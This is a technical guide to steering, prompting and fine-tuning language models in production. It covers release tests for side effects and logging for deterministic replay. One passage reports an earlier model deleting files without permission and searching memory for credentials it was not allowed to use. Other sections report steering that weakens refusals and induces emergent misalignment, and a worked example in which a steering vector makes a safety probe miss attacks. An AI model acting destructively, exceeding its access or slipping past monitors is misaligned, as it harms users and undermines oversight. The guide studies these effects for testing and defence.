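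The *Science* version also reports that newer and larger models were more steerable. Most steering research uses small models, and this result suggests that the technique won't stop working on larger ones. But larger models are also better at following prompts. On AxBench at layer 20, difference of means scored 0.14 higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while prompting scored 0.34 higher. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested thirteen models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that both methods improved with size, but prompting improved more. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about equal in large ones.

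These comparisons use open models, most with under 15 billion parameters, and include no frontier models. If the trend continues, prompting is probably an even harder baseline to beat on frontier models.

### Why steering is uneven

Average scores hide a lot of variation between concepts. Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using two kinds of vector and up to 45 strengths, which produced about 1.4 million outputs. A language model labelled each output as under-steered, successful or over-steered. For the concept "contains emojis", an answer without any is under-steered, a sensible answer with a few is successful, and an answer made only of emojis is over-steered.

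Across all strengths, between 11% and 23% of outputs were successes, depending on the model and the kind of vector. This average includes many strengths that were bound to fail, so a tuned system would do better. However, no single strength worked well for all concepts and prompts. When the strength is too low, the model ignores the concept, and when it is too high, the model writes nonsense. Some concepts have a wide range of strengths that work between these two failures, and others have almost no such range. The range also shifts with the prompt, but by less than it does with the concept.

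Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to control, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for features such as asking a clarifying question. This is consistent with the weak IFEval results for steering alone.

Setting a strength is difficult partly because the same number can have different effects with different vectors and models. On two of the three models, vectors taken from probes needed strengths about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reduces this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer. A strength of 0.25 then means roughly the same thing in different models, though this doesn't widen the range of usable strengths for a difficult concept.

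Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well a steering vector will work in a product. Much of the early evidence for steering came from these tests, where the model answers with one letter and a vector succeeds by shifting the probability of a single token. In free text, the vector usually acts on every token, and the answer has to stay coherent and true.

Braun and colleagues tested steering on summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers, and found that it could control topic, sentiment and readability. With the smallest Llama model, an encouraging prompt moved the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering moved it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Above strength 2, quality fell substantially across the models. They first invented facts that suited the requested sentiment and then, at even higher strengths, repeated words associated with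 it, neither of which a multiple-choice test would detect. Adding a prompt reduced the amount of steering needed. Shifting sentiment by 0.5 in Gemma 12B took a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt.

Two projects from 2026 try to predict whether steering will succeed. One of them, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measures how well a concept's representation lines up with the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. Across 24 families of concepts and five models, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect that steering could achieve. Difference of means fails when a model represents a concept nonlinearly. The tests measured shifts in probability under controlled conditions, so the measure is more useful for ruling out concepts that are unlikely to respond to steering than for predicting good free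 text.

For each request, Fan and colleagues' predictor compares steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens of an answer and predicts whether the result will be under-steering, success or over-steering. For difference-of-means vectors, it achieved a macro-F1 of about 0.72 on concepts it had not seen (the score is averaged over the three outcomes, and 1 is perfect). It detected over-steering best, catching 87% to 93% of cases, and misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as under-steering. When the researchers used it to choose which steering strengths to try, the search reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. This makes tuning much less work, but an operator still has to check the resulting answers.

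### The case for steering in production

Supporters of steering argue that it works with concepts the model already has, that an operator can adjust it by degrees, and that it needs little data. It does need little data. Beaglehole and colleagues' method uses 64 labelled prompts, and Fan and colleagues use 100 examples per concept. But a prompt needs no training data, so this is an advantage only over fine-tuning. Graded control is an advantage over prompts, but the evidence for it is best for methods like DIAL that train on intermediate levels. With a simple vector, increasing the strength may take the model from no effect to broken text.

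Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered activations with those that a prompt produces. At the layer where they added a constant vector, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, though later layers partly corrected this. A constant vector can thus produce the right behaviour through an internal state that the model would not reach by following an instruction, which weakens the argument about the model's own concepts.

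Steering must be tuned for each concept, is weak at producing exact formats, requires access to the model's internals and can harm other behaviours. It is probably best suited to behaviours that a prompt has measurably failed to produce, such as those that go against a model's habits. In those cases, the evidence favours keeping the prompt and adding steering.

Ostermann and colleagues rate these methods on their eight criteria, based on earlier research. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means they regularly report it as a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, sparse or heavily dependent on the task.

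| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | Steering: difference of means | Steering: trained vector | Steering: sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | + | + | + |
| Computing efficiency | + | − | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | + | 0 | − |
| Ease of combining | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
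| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues give steering a zero in ten of its 24 ratings, including every rating for usability and for combining several controls. They give prompting three zeros, for reliability, generalisation and specificity, because small changes in wording can change the result. They call their ratings indicative rather than definitive.

The plus rating for the reliability of difference-of-means steering seems too high. Reliability here means stable behaviour across repeated trials and varied inputs, but Fan and colleagues found that success with these vectors depends heavily on the concept and the steering strength, and to a lesser degree on the prompt. A zero would fit that evidence better and would put this kind of steering level with prompting on reliability instead of ahead of it.

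## Testing what else a control changes

A control that produces the intended behaviour can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering does this. They listed 67 behaviours, steered three open models towards each one that responded to steering, and had another model score the answers for all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Each steering vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects depend on what the vector represents. Many of the side effects follow one pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse, but about half remained when the researchers removed it.

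An operator can look for side effects with a release test, which compares the model with and without the control on the same requests. The steps below start with the checks that take the least work, so that a bad control fails early. The operator should set the limits for passing before seeing any results. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing again whenever the steering vector, layer or strength changes. The operator should also retest after rewording a prompt or retraining an adapter.

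### Target behaviour and general ability

The first step is to measure the target behaviour on held-out requests, which nobody used to write the prompt, train the adapter or choose the steering strength. A control fails this step if the improvement disappears on those requests or the behaviour appears where it doesn't belong, such as JSON in a reply to a customer.

A control can also reduce a model's general ability, sometimes severely. The model may give fewer correct answers or produce text that no longer makes sense. In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to resist jailbreaks. When they steered it on every request, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 97% to 34%.

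Fine-tuning can cause forgetting, in which a model loses abilities that the new examples don't exercise. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three small models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B then scored between 58.0% and 62.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Runs on the same training data differed by at most 2.1 points, so the choice of data must account for part of that range. An average score can also miss forgetting in areas that the benchmark leaves out, such as a language that only some customers use, so tests should include the operator's own tasks.

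### Harmful and harmless requests

Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to learn the trait, and removes the vector afterwards. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed. But with the hallucination vector at full strength, the share of harmful requests that the models answered fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, while hallucination stayed at 70% or above. Measuring only ability and the target behaviour would have missed this drop, which was the largest effect.

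In this case the side effect was an improvement, and it may have mostly repaired damage from the training data. Without steering, models fine-tuned on hallucination examples answered 61% to 91% of harmful requests, compared with 8% to 48% for models fine-tuned on sycophancy examples.

A single safety benchmark can miss a control's side effects. When Tang and colleagues applied preventative steering against sycophancy to Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 48% on one benchmark, the score on a second fell from 67% to 61%, and unsafe compliance on a third rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise, but the 17-point rise is hard to attribute to noise.

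Vectors built from harmless examples can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues built one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to produce JSON. On Llama-3-8B, the first vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the JSON vector raised valid JSON from 61% to 74% and harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. In a preliminary test, including harmful requests in the data used to build the vector made the increase in harmful answers smaller.

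*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited contrastive vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. On plain requests, steering mostly changed this share by less than 15 percentage points. Under simple jailbreak attacks the changes were much larger, and across the audit they ranged from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made them refuse more requests, including many more harmless ones.

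Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. Under one kind of attack, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. But removing the overlapping part typically reduced the changes by only 15% to 25%, and Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this overlap and the effect on refusals in their models. An operator could screen vectors by calculating the overlap, but a low value doesn't justify skipping the safety test.

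Ong and colleagues do offer a better forecast. From ordinary text, they learn a matrix W that predicts how activations change between the steered layer and a later one, where a probe r reads each behaviour. The forecast side effect of a vector v is

(Wv) · r

For the largest forecast effects, the forecast direction was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. That is accurate enough to decide which behaviours to test first.

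The test also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. One steering method in Weng and colleagues' comparison blocked 99% of jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, but it also reduced the model's compliance with such harmless requests from 92.8% to 8.4%.

False refusals are also the main side effect of output filters. The test set should contain harmless requests close to the forbidden subject, because ordinary traffic makes a filter look better than it is. In Google DeepMind's cyberattack tests, false alarms were far more common on harmless security questions than on ordinary prompts.

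A new line in a system prompt can cause false refusals by conflicting with an existing line. Suppose a shop's prompt tells the model to answer all questions about products, and someone adds "never give medical advice". A customer asks whether a hand cream contains nut oil. The model may refuse, or it may answer one wording of the question and refuse another. Training a model to rank the operator above the user doesn't resolve this conflict, because both instructions come from the operator. Whoever maintains the prompt should look for instructions that could conflict, decide the right answer for each case, and add those cases to the test.

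### Broad misalignment from narrow changes

Fine-tuning on unsafe examples from one narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can do the same. They computed vectors from the difference between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original, then steered the original with them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer on two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI:

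| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | 0% / 0% | 20% / 29% | 23% / 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code | 2% / 4% | 22% / 33% | 58% / 62% |
| Gemma3-12B, insecure code | 3% / 3% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 15% |
| Llama3.1-8B, insecure code | 2% / 4% | 1% / 8% | 20% / 34% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, secure code | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 0% / 0% |

Steering did more harm than fine-tuning in all six models that Cao and colleagues tested on insecure code. They steered by adding a multiple of the average change that fine-tuning had made, so the result doesn't show that steering is inherently more dangerous. The vector from secure code caused no harmful answers.

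The last row is more worrying for people who fine-tune, because even training on secure code raised the rate of harmful answers to 10% and 15%. An operator should therefore run the full safety test on every adapter, including those trained on examples that look harmless.

Cao and colleagues also show why a safety test has to check whether answers are coherent. As they increased the steering strength in one experiment, harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37% and then fell to 0%. At that last setting only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the fall to 0% doesn't show that the model had become safe.

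### Honesty and misleading names

An honesty test checks whether the model agrees with users who are wrong, invents facts or hides what it has done. It should also include users who are right, because a control against flattery may just make the model disagree more with everyone.

Changing a model's refusals can affect its honesty. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering's side effects, suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic. Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but in two small models one form of this steering caused large changes in measures of implicit bias and political views.

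Steering towards one behaviour can strengthen a second, even when steering towards the second weakens the first. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

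A steering vector's name can also be a poor guide to its effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests on an earlier version of the model, which sometimes took destructive actions during coding work, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut real transcripts just before such an action, then let the model continue under different steering vectors. Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, while steering towards negative ones such as frustration and paranoia reduced them.

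The model also deliberated less when steered towards positive emotions and more when steered towards negative ones. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push it to act at once and negative ones to stop and think. An operator who chose "relaxed" to get a pleasant coding assistant could get a reckless one. Some vectors do have the effect their names suggest, since steering towards "cautious" and "perfectionist" reduced destructive actions.

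In another transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it had no permission to use. Amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made this search much less likely, often because the model refused to go on. Suppressing the feature also made the search less likely, but because the model pursued the task in ordinary ways instead. In some other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common and stronger amplification produced refusals, a pattern that testing a single strength would not have revealed.

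### Long conversations and combined controls

The steering audits by Xiong, Li, Tang, Ong and their colleagues score answers to single requests, so they don't show whether a control behaves differently after forty turns. A system prompt stays at the beginning as the conversation grows, so its influence may fade. A steering vector acts on every new token, and the model's steered answers stay in the context for later turns, so its influence may build up. Either failure would appear as a difference between early and late turns, such as the assistant no longer following a rule or its friendliness becoming gushing.

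Operators can use scripted conversations to score a model's response to the same request at different turns, such as 1, 10 and 30. For agents, Anthropic's method of cutting off real transcripts just before a risky moment is worth copying, because it tests the model's next decision after a realistic history without waiting for the situation to arise again.

The last step is to turn on everything that will run in production. Two controls that work separately can interfere, particularly a steering vector and a probe. If a probe's score before squeezing is w·h + b, steering changes it to

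w·(h + λv) + b = (w·h + b) + λ(w·v)

Suppose an attack normally scores 1, which the sigmoid converts to 0.73, and the probe flags anything above 0.5. With λ = 4 and w·v = −0.5, steering lowers the score by 2 to −1, or 0.27 after the sigmoid, so the probe misses the attack. If the probe reads a later layer than the one steered, λ(w·v) only approximates the shift. An operator who knows about the problem can retrain the probe on steered activations.

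Four controls can be on or off in 16 combinations, which is a lot to test at every release. A reasonable compromise is to test all four together and then switch off one at a time. This takes five runs and shows which control causes a problem.

### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering intervenes only when a detector finds the unwanted trait or a request that calls for intervention. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate g that reads each token's activation and gives a number between 0 and 1. For a simple steering vector, their method replaces h with

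h + g(h)λv, where g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

The gate is a probe trained on 32 examples with the trait and 32 without it. With λ = 2, a token that the gate scores at 0.95 gets 1.9v, and one that it scores at 0.05 gets 0.1v.

A demonstration of the method steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model began to write about programming under ordinary steering, but continued the story with the gate.

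Under the same limits on lost ability, Qwen2.5-7B gave toxic answers to 14.2% of test prompts when steered with an ordinary vector and 9.8% with a gated one, compared with 29.4% without steering. The gate allowed stronger steering where it was needed because it reduced the damage on ordinary text.

Weng and colleagues instead decide once per request whether to steer, by measuring how much of the request's activation lies in a region typical of requests that need steering. This check raised the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34% back to 95%, with no loss of protection on the jailbreak test they used for the comparison. *GAPS* (2026) also chooses which neurons to steer, changing a neuron only if its activation fits the unwanted concept better than the desired one.

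A gate reduces side effects only on requests where it stays closed, and some designs have proofs that cover those requests. When the gate opens, the steering vector has all its usual effects. The gate can also open on a harmless request or stay closed on a harmful one, and Weng and colleagues warn that an attacker might write requests that keep it closed. The release test should therefore score the gate's errors separately from the effects of steering.

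### An example of an acceptance table

Imagine that a shop's assistant agrees too readily with customers. If someone insists that the returns period is 90 days when it is 30, the assistant often gives in. The shop tries a new instruction in the system prompt, an adapter trained on corrected conversations, and a vector that steers away from sycophancy without a gate. All the numbers are invented, and each comes from 500 requests:

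| Test | Limit | No control | Prompt | Adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects false claims in new requests | At least 85% | 58% | 87% | 95% | 89% |
| Answers general questions correctly | At least 76% | 78% | 78% | 74% | 77% |
| Answers harmful requests | At most 2% | 1% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Refuses harmless requests | At most 5% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Contradicts true claims | At most 5% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 11% |
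| Corrects false claims at turn 30 | At least 80% | 51% | 82% | 94% | 90% |
| Probe misses attacks, all controls on | At most 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 16% |

Only the prompt passes. The adapter corrects false claims best, but it has lost general ability and answers too many harmful requests. The shop could add refusals and ordinary questions to the adapter's training examples and retrain it.

The steering vector fails because it makes the probe miss attacks and makes the assistant contradict customers who are right. Retraining the probe on steered activations might fix the missed attacks. The contradictions are harder to fix, because the vector seems to make the assistant disagree with customers whether or not they are right. A gate that decides when to apply the vector would help only if it could tell false claims from true ones.

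The prompt's pass is provisional because it clears the limit by only 2 points, and with 500 requests, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The result at turn 30 has the same problem. Before releasing the prompt, the shop should run both tests on 2,000 requests, which would halve the margin of error.

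## Logging a control and replaying an output

When a customer complains about an answer from three weeks ago, the operator has to work out what the model received, which controls were running and whether one of them caused the answer. The most direct check is to replay the request from its log, then switch off one control at a time and see what changes. Replaying requires a log of every setting that affected the output. It also requires serving software that computes the same answer from the same settings, which standard serving software often doesn't do.

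### What to record for each control

| Control | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact text the model received, including earlier turns, retrieved documents and template markers |
| Output filter | Filter version, score, threshold, action taken, and the answer before the filter changed it |
| Fine-tuning | Checksum of the adapter, or of all the weights after full fine-tuning |
| Steering | Checksum of the vector, layer, token positions, strength and operation, with any threshold or gate score |
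| Probe | Checksum of the probe, layer, score, threshold and action taken |
| All of these | Model version, sampling settings and random seed, output text, serving software and its settings, type and number of processors |

A checksum is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. File names and paths are weaker evidence that a file is unchanged, because someone can replace the file and keep its name.

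The log should contain the prompt as the template assembled it. The template for Llama 3.2, a family of open models, normally inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the same request produces a different prompt the next day. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that this alone could make up to 37.6% of results differ when a test ran past midnight, which at first looked like a hardware problem.

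The log should include a filter's score, because a filter that is a language model may score the same text slightly differently on a second run. It should also keep any answer the filter blocked, since otherwise nobody can tell later whether the block was a false alarm.

Token positions are easy to record ambiguously. An instruction to "steer the answer" may or may not include the last position of the prompt, and that difference can change the first word of the answer.

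### A record of one steered request

Suppose the shop runs Llama-3.1-70B itself and steers it away from sycophancy. A customer has insisted that the returns period is 90 days. One complete record might contain the following invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request and time | 7f3a-0192, 4 December 2026, 10:15:02 UTC |
| Model | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 16-bit weights, checksum 9c1e… |
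| Prompt | Full assembled text, 412 tokens |
| Output | Full text, 88 tokens, ended normally |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed 42, at most 300 tokens |
| Adapter | None |
| Steering vector | sycophancy-v3, checksum 41bd…, scaled to length 1 |
| Layer | 32, after the layer has added its output |
| Operation and strength | Addition, −4.0 (request override; server default −3.0) |
| Token positions | Last prompt token and every generated token |
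| Gate | None |
| Output filter | refunds-2.1, score 0.08, threshold 0.50, passed |
| Probe | attack-v5, checksum e07a…, layer 40, score 0.03, threshold 0.50, no action |
| Serving software | vLLM 0.26.0 with steering plug-in 1.0, batch-invariant mode on, FlashAttention-3 |
| Hardware | Four H100 processors, each layer split across all four |

Temperature and top-p control how the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, and the seed fixes the random numbers it uses. To replay the request, the shop loads the same files, compares their checksums with those in the log and sends the saved prompt with the same settings. If the output matches, the shop can repeat the request with a steering strength of 0. A single different answer would be weak evidence of the vector's effect, because at temperature 0.7 a small shift in the probabilities can change the wording by chance. Running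 both versions with 50 seeds would show how often the vector changes what the assistant tells the customer about returns.

A customer of a closed model can record only the text it sent and received, its own filter's scores, and whatever model version and seed the provider exposes. The saved output is the main record, because a fixed seed may not give the same answer twice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, which still diverged at a small number of token positions.

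### Steering settings in vLLM Hook and other tools

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models, and it doesn't normally let operators change activations. IBM's vLLM Hook is a plug-in that adds this ability. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, divide its use into three steps:

1. Build: the operator computes a steering vector and chooses where to apply it, working with the model outside vLLM.
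2. Probe: the operator writes a configuration file that identifies the model and gives the steering method, coefficient (the strength), layers and path to the vector. Despite its name, this step doesn't involve training a classifier.
3. Program: vLLM starts with the plug-in, which edits activations at the chosen layers as the model generates text.

A request can override the default method, coefficient, layers and vector, so two customers on the same server can get different steering at the same time. A saved configuration file shows only the defaults. In the shop's example, a replay from the file would use a coefficient of −3.0 when the original request used −4.0. The log has to record the settings the server applied to each request.

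vLLM Hook can also capture activations without changing them. The configuration specifies which layers and token positions to save, and the plug-in returns the activations with the answer or writes them to disk under a run ID. By default, it builds steering and capture into CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of operations that save time on Nvidia processors. It also supports hooks that run without these graphs. An operator should log which method it used, since the two run through different code.

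In *Setting up worker-defined steering concepts*, from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, a request names only a concept, such as "_worker/slang". The strength is set in the configuration of the worker, the process that runs the model, alongside two text files of paired formal and slang phrases that define the concept. If someone edits one phrase, the next restart can produce a different vector under the same name. A request log with only the concept's name would not show the change, so the operator should also log the strength, the checksums of both files and the worker's identity. The worker matters because, during a staggered restart, one worker may have the new files while another still has the old ones.

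### What to store and what to sample

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, a request of 1,000 tokens needs

8,192 × 2 bytes × 1,000 tokens × 80 layers ≈ 1.3 GB

to store one activation per token at every layer. The text takes about 4 kB, at roughly four characters per token.

| Stored item | One request of 1,000 tokens | One million such requests |
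|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 kB | 4 GB |
| One projection value per token at one layer | 2 kB | 2 GB |
| Activations at one layer | 16 MB | 16 TB |
| Activations at all 80 layers | 1.3 GB | 1,300 TB |
| Steering vector | 16 kB | 16 kB, stored once |

The total grows further if the operator also logs the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate about 5.9 GB for all three kinds of activation over 1,500 tokens. Compression helps only a little. Goodfire's compressed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 33 TB for 3 billion tokens, or 11 kB per token.

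Storing all activations is rarely worthwhile, because an operator that has kept the text can usually recompute them. The operator runs the model once over the prompt and finished answer, applying the original steering at the same positions. Small rounding differences may remain in the activations, but they can't change the text, which is already fixed. Recomputing activations therefore works even when trying to regenerate the answer produces different text.

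It makes sense to log the text, settings and scores for every request, and to add projection values for steered ones. With capping, the projection before the edit shows at which tokens the cap changed the activations. Full activations are better kept only for flagged requests and a small random sample. Saving one layer's activations for one request in 1,000 would take about 16 GB per million requests. The operator can compare the saved activations with recomputed ones to check that the live system applied the right vector to the right request.

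### Why the same settings can give different answers

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs sums over thousands of numbers at every layer.

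The order of the additions changes because servers process requests in batches. The software uses different routines, called kernels, for different batch sizes, and these may group the additions differently. Other requests in the batch therefore affect the rounding in a customer's answer, even though their text never mixes with the customer's. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent answers at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token.

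Researchers asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight gave as "New York City".

Rounding can change a token only when the two best candidates have nearly equal scores. Cooper and colleagues found that the gap between these scores was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and that switching between types of graphics processor (GPU) shifted the gap by a median of about 0.06. A long answer has many such positions, and one changed token alters the input to every later step. In a test in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

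Different hardware can also change the output. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of Nvidia GPU at temperature 0. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least one pair of GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems.

Most of these differences may not matter to a customer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave 1,319 school maths problems to a Qwen model on a standard server at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. But an operator who replays one of those 33 to investigate an error might not be able to reproduce it.

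### Batch-invariant computation

Batch-invariant computation makes each request's arithmetic independent of the other requests in its batch, usually by fixing the order of additions. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers were identical. At temperatures above 0, the operator must also fix the seed to replay an output.

The early versions were slow. Thinking Machines Lab's test workload took 26 seconds on standard vLLM and 42 seconds with its improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang. The setting can also slow responses for customers who don't need it. When Gond and colleagues added one request that required deterministic output to ten that didn't, SGLang's total speed was about 415 tokens per second, against 931 when all eleven ran normally.

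An alternative method generates tokens at normal speed, then checks them in groups using a fixed order of additions. If it finds a difference, it goes back to the last token that matched. It checks only requests that need exact replay, and more than half of those finish without going back.

Deterministic serving has since become much faster. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead during generation. Exact replay is now practical for many operators that run their own models, though they may have to do some engineering to get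 the smaller slowdowns.

Batch invariance doesn't make outputs match across deployments. Xin and colleagues tune their fixed values to the operator's traffic, and changing those values can change the text, so the log should record them. It should also record the choice of attention software. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists different defaults for different GPUs, so a replay on new hardware may use different attention code without warning.

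Cooper and colleagues went further and made the model's linear layers use the same arithmetic on three types of GPU. The generated text then matched across all three in 11 of 12 tests. In the other test, the text differed on one problem because of an attention kernel they hadn't standardized. Most operators would find it easier to keep a replay server with the original type and number of GPUs.

### Whether steering makes replay harder

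Adding a vector shouldn't by itself make replay much harder, because each number in the activation receives one addition and there is no long sum to reorder. Thinking Machines Lab treats such operations as batch-invariant. Projection and capping first compute h·d, which in this example is a sum of 8,192 products, so the steering code must add them in a fixed order.

A yes-or-no gate is riskier because a rounding difference can turn the whole vector on or off when the score is very close to the threshold. Capping is less sensitive because its edit grows gradually from zero at the threshold.

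Caching can cause a larger problem. Servers save attention data for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way. If steering acts on those tokens, the saved data at later layers depends on the steering vector and its strength. A request could then reuse data computed under different steering, and the operator could not explain the output from that request's log alone. The operator should confirm that the cache separates requests by steering settings, or steer only after the shared part of the prompt.

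vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature with a list of tested models and a fixed order of additions for adapters, but it doesn't mention steering. It also changes how vLLM uses CUDA graphs in some configurations, as vLLM Hook's default method does. An operator that wants both should therefore test them together.

Xin and colleagues' test is worth copying. They run a request once for reference, then rerun it alongside different requests, in another position in the batch and with more or less of the prompt already cached. They compare the exact probabilities of the first 16 output tokens, which can reveal a difference before it changes the text. The test should also mix sampling settings, because SGLang's deterministic mode reproduced seeded outputs when every request used ordinary temperature sampling, but failed in all 20 cases where a neighbouring request used temperature 0 or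 top-p.

### Models spread over many processors

Llama-3.1-70B needs about 140 GB for its weights alone, so operators usually split it across several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes part of the result, and the GPUs then add their parts. Four GPUs group the additions differently from eight, which can change the output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by using the same tree of pairwise additions for any number of GPUs. Without such a method, a replay has to use the same number of GPUs as the original run.

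Steering and capture also work differently when a model is split across GPUs. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes another plug-in for vLLM, applies steering on every GPU because each needs the edited activation to continue. It captures the activation from only one GPU because they all hold identical copies once they have combined their results. Capturing earlier would record only part of the activation.

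The software must also track which request each token belongs to. Servers join tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and may split a long prompt into several pieces. vLLM-Lens uses the boundaries between requests to limit steering to the tokens of the request that specified it. Goodfire attaches a sequence ID and token position to each activation it saves. An error could apply one customer's vector to another customer's answer or save a customer's activations under the wrong name.

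Some models' outputs depend on the batch for reasons other than rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that if each sub-network can accept only a limited number of tokens, other requests can affect which sub-networks a token uses. Fixing the order of additions would not prevent this, so an operator that needs replay should choose a design without such limits.

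### The privacy cost

Logging activations instead of text can still reveal the text. Before the first layer, anyone with the model's vocabulary table can match an activation to its token. At later layers, someone with the model could test guesses about the text by running each guess through it and comparing the activations. Desai and colleagues use the model's output matrix to turn activations from intermediate layers into likely next words, which could expose parts of an answer.

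An operator should protect stored activations at least as carefully as the conversation, and delete them when it deletes the text. Projection values reveal much less about the wording, but they can still be sensitive, for example if the direction tracks a user's distress and the log links the values to an account.

Some operators aren't allowed to keep customers' prompts or the model's answers. One user describes this restriction in a vLLM forum thread, *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, and asks for running maxima, averages and histograms that the server could collect without saving individual activations. An operator could use these statistics to detect that activations have shifted since last month, but not to reconstruct a disputed answer. Under this restriction, an operator can run replay tests only on invented requests.

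## What an outside auditor can check

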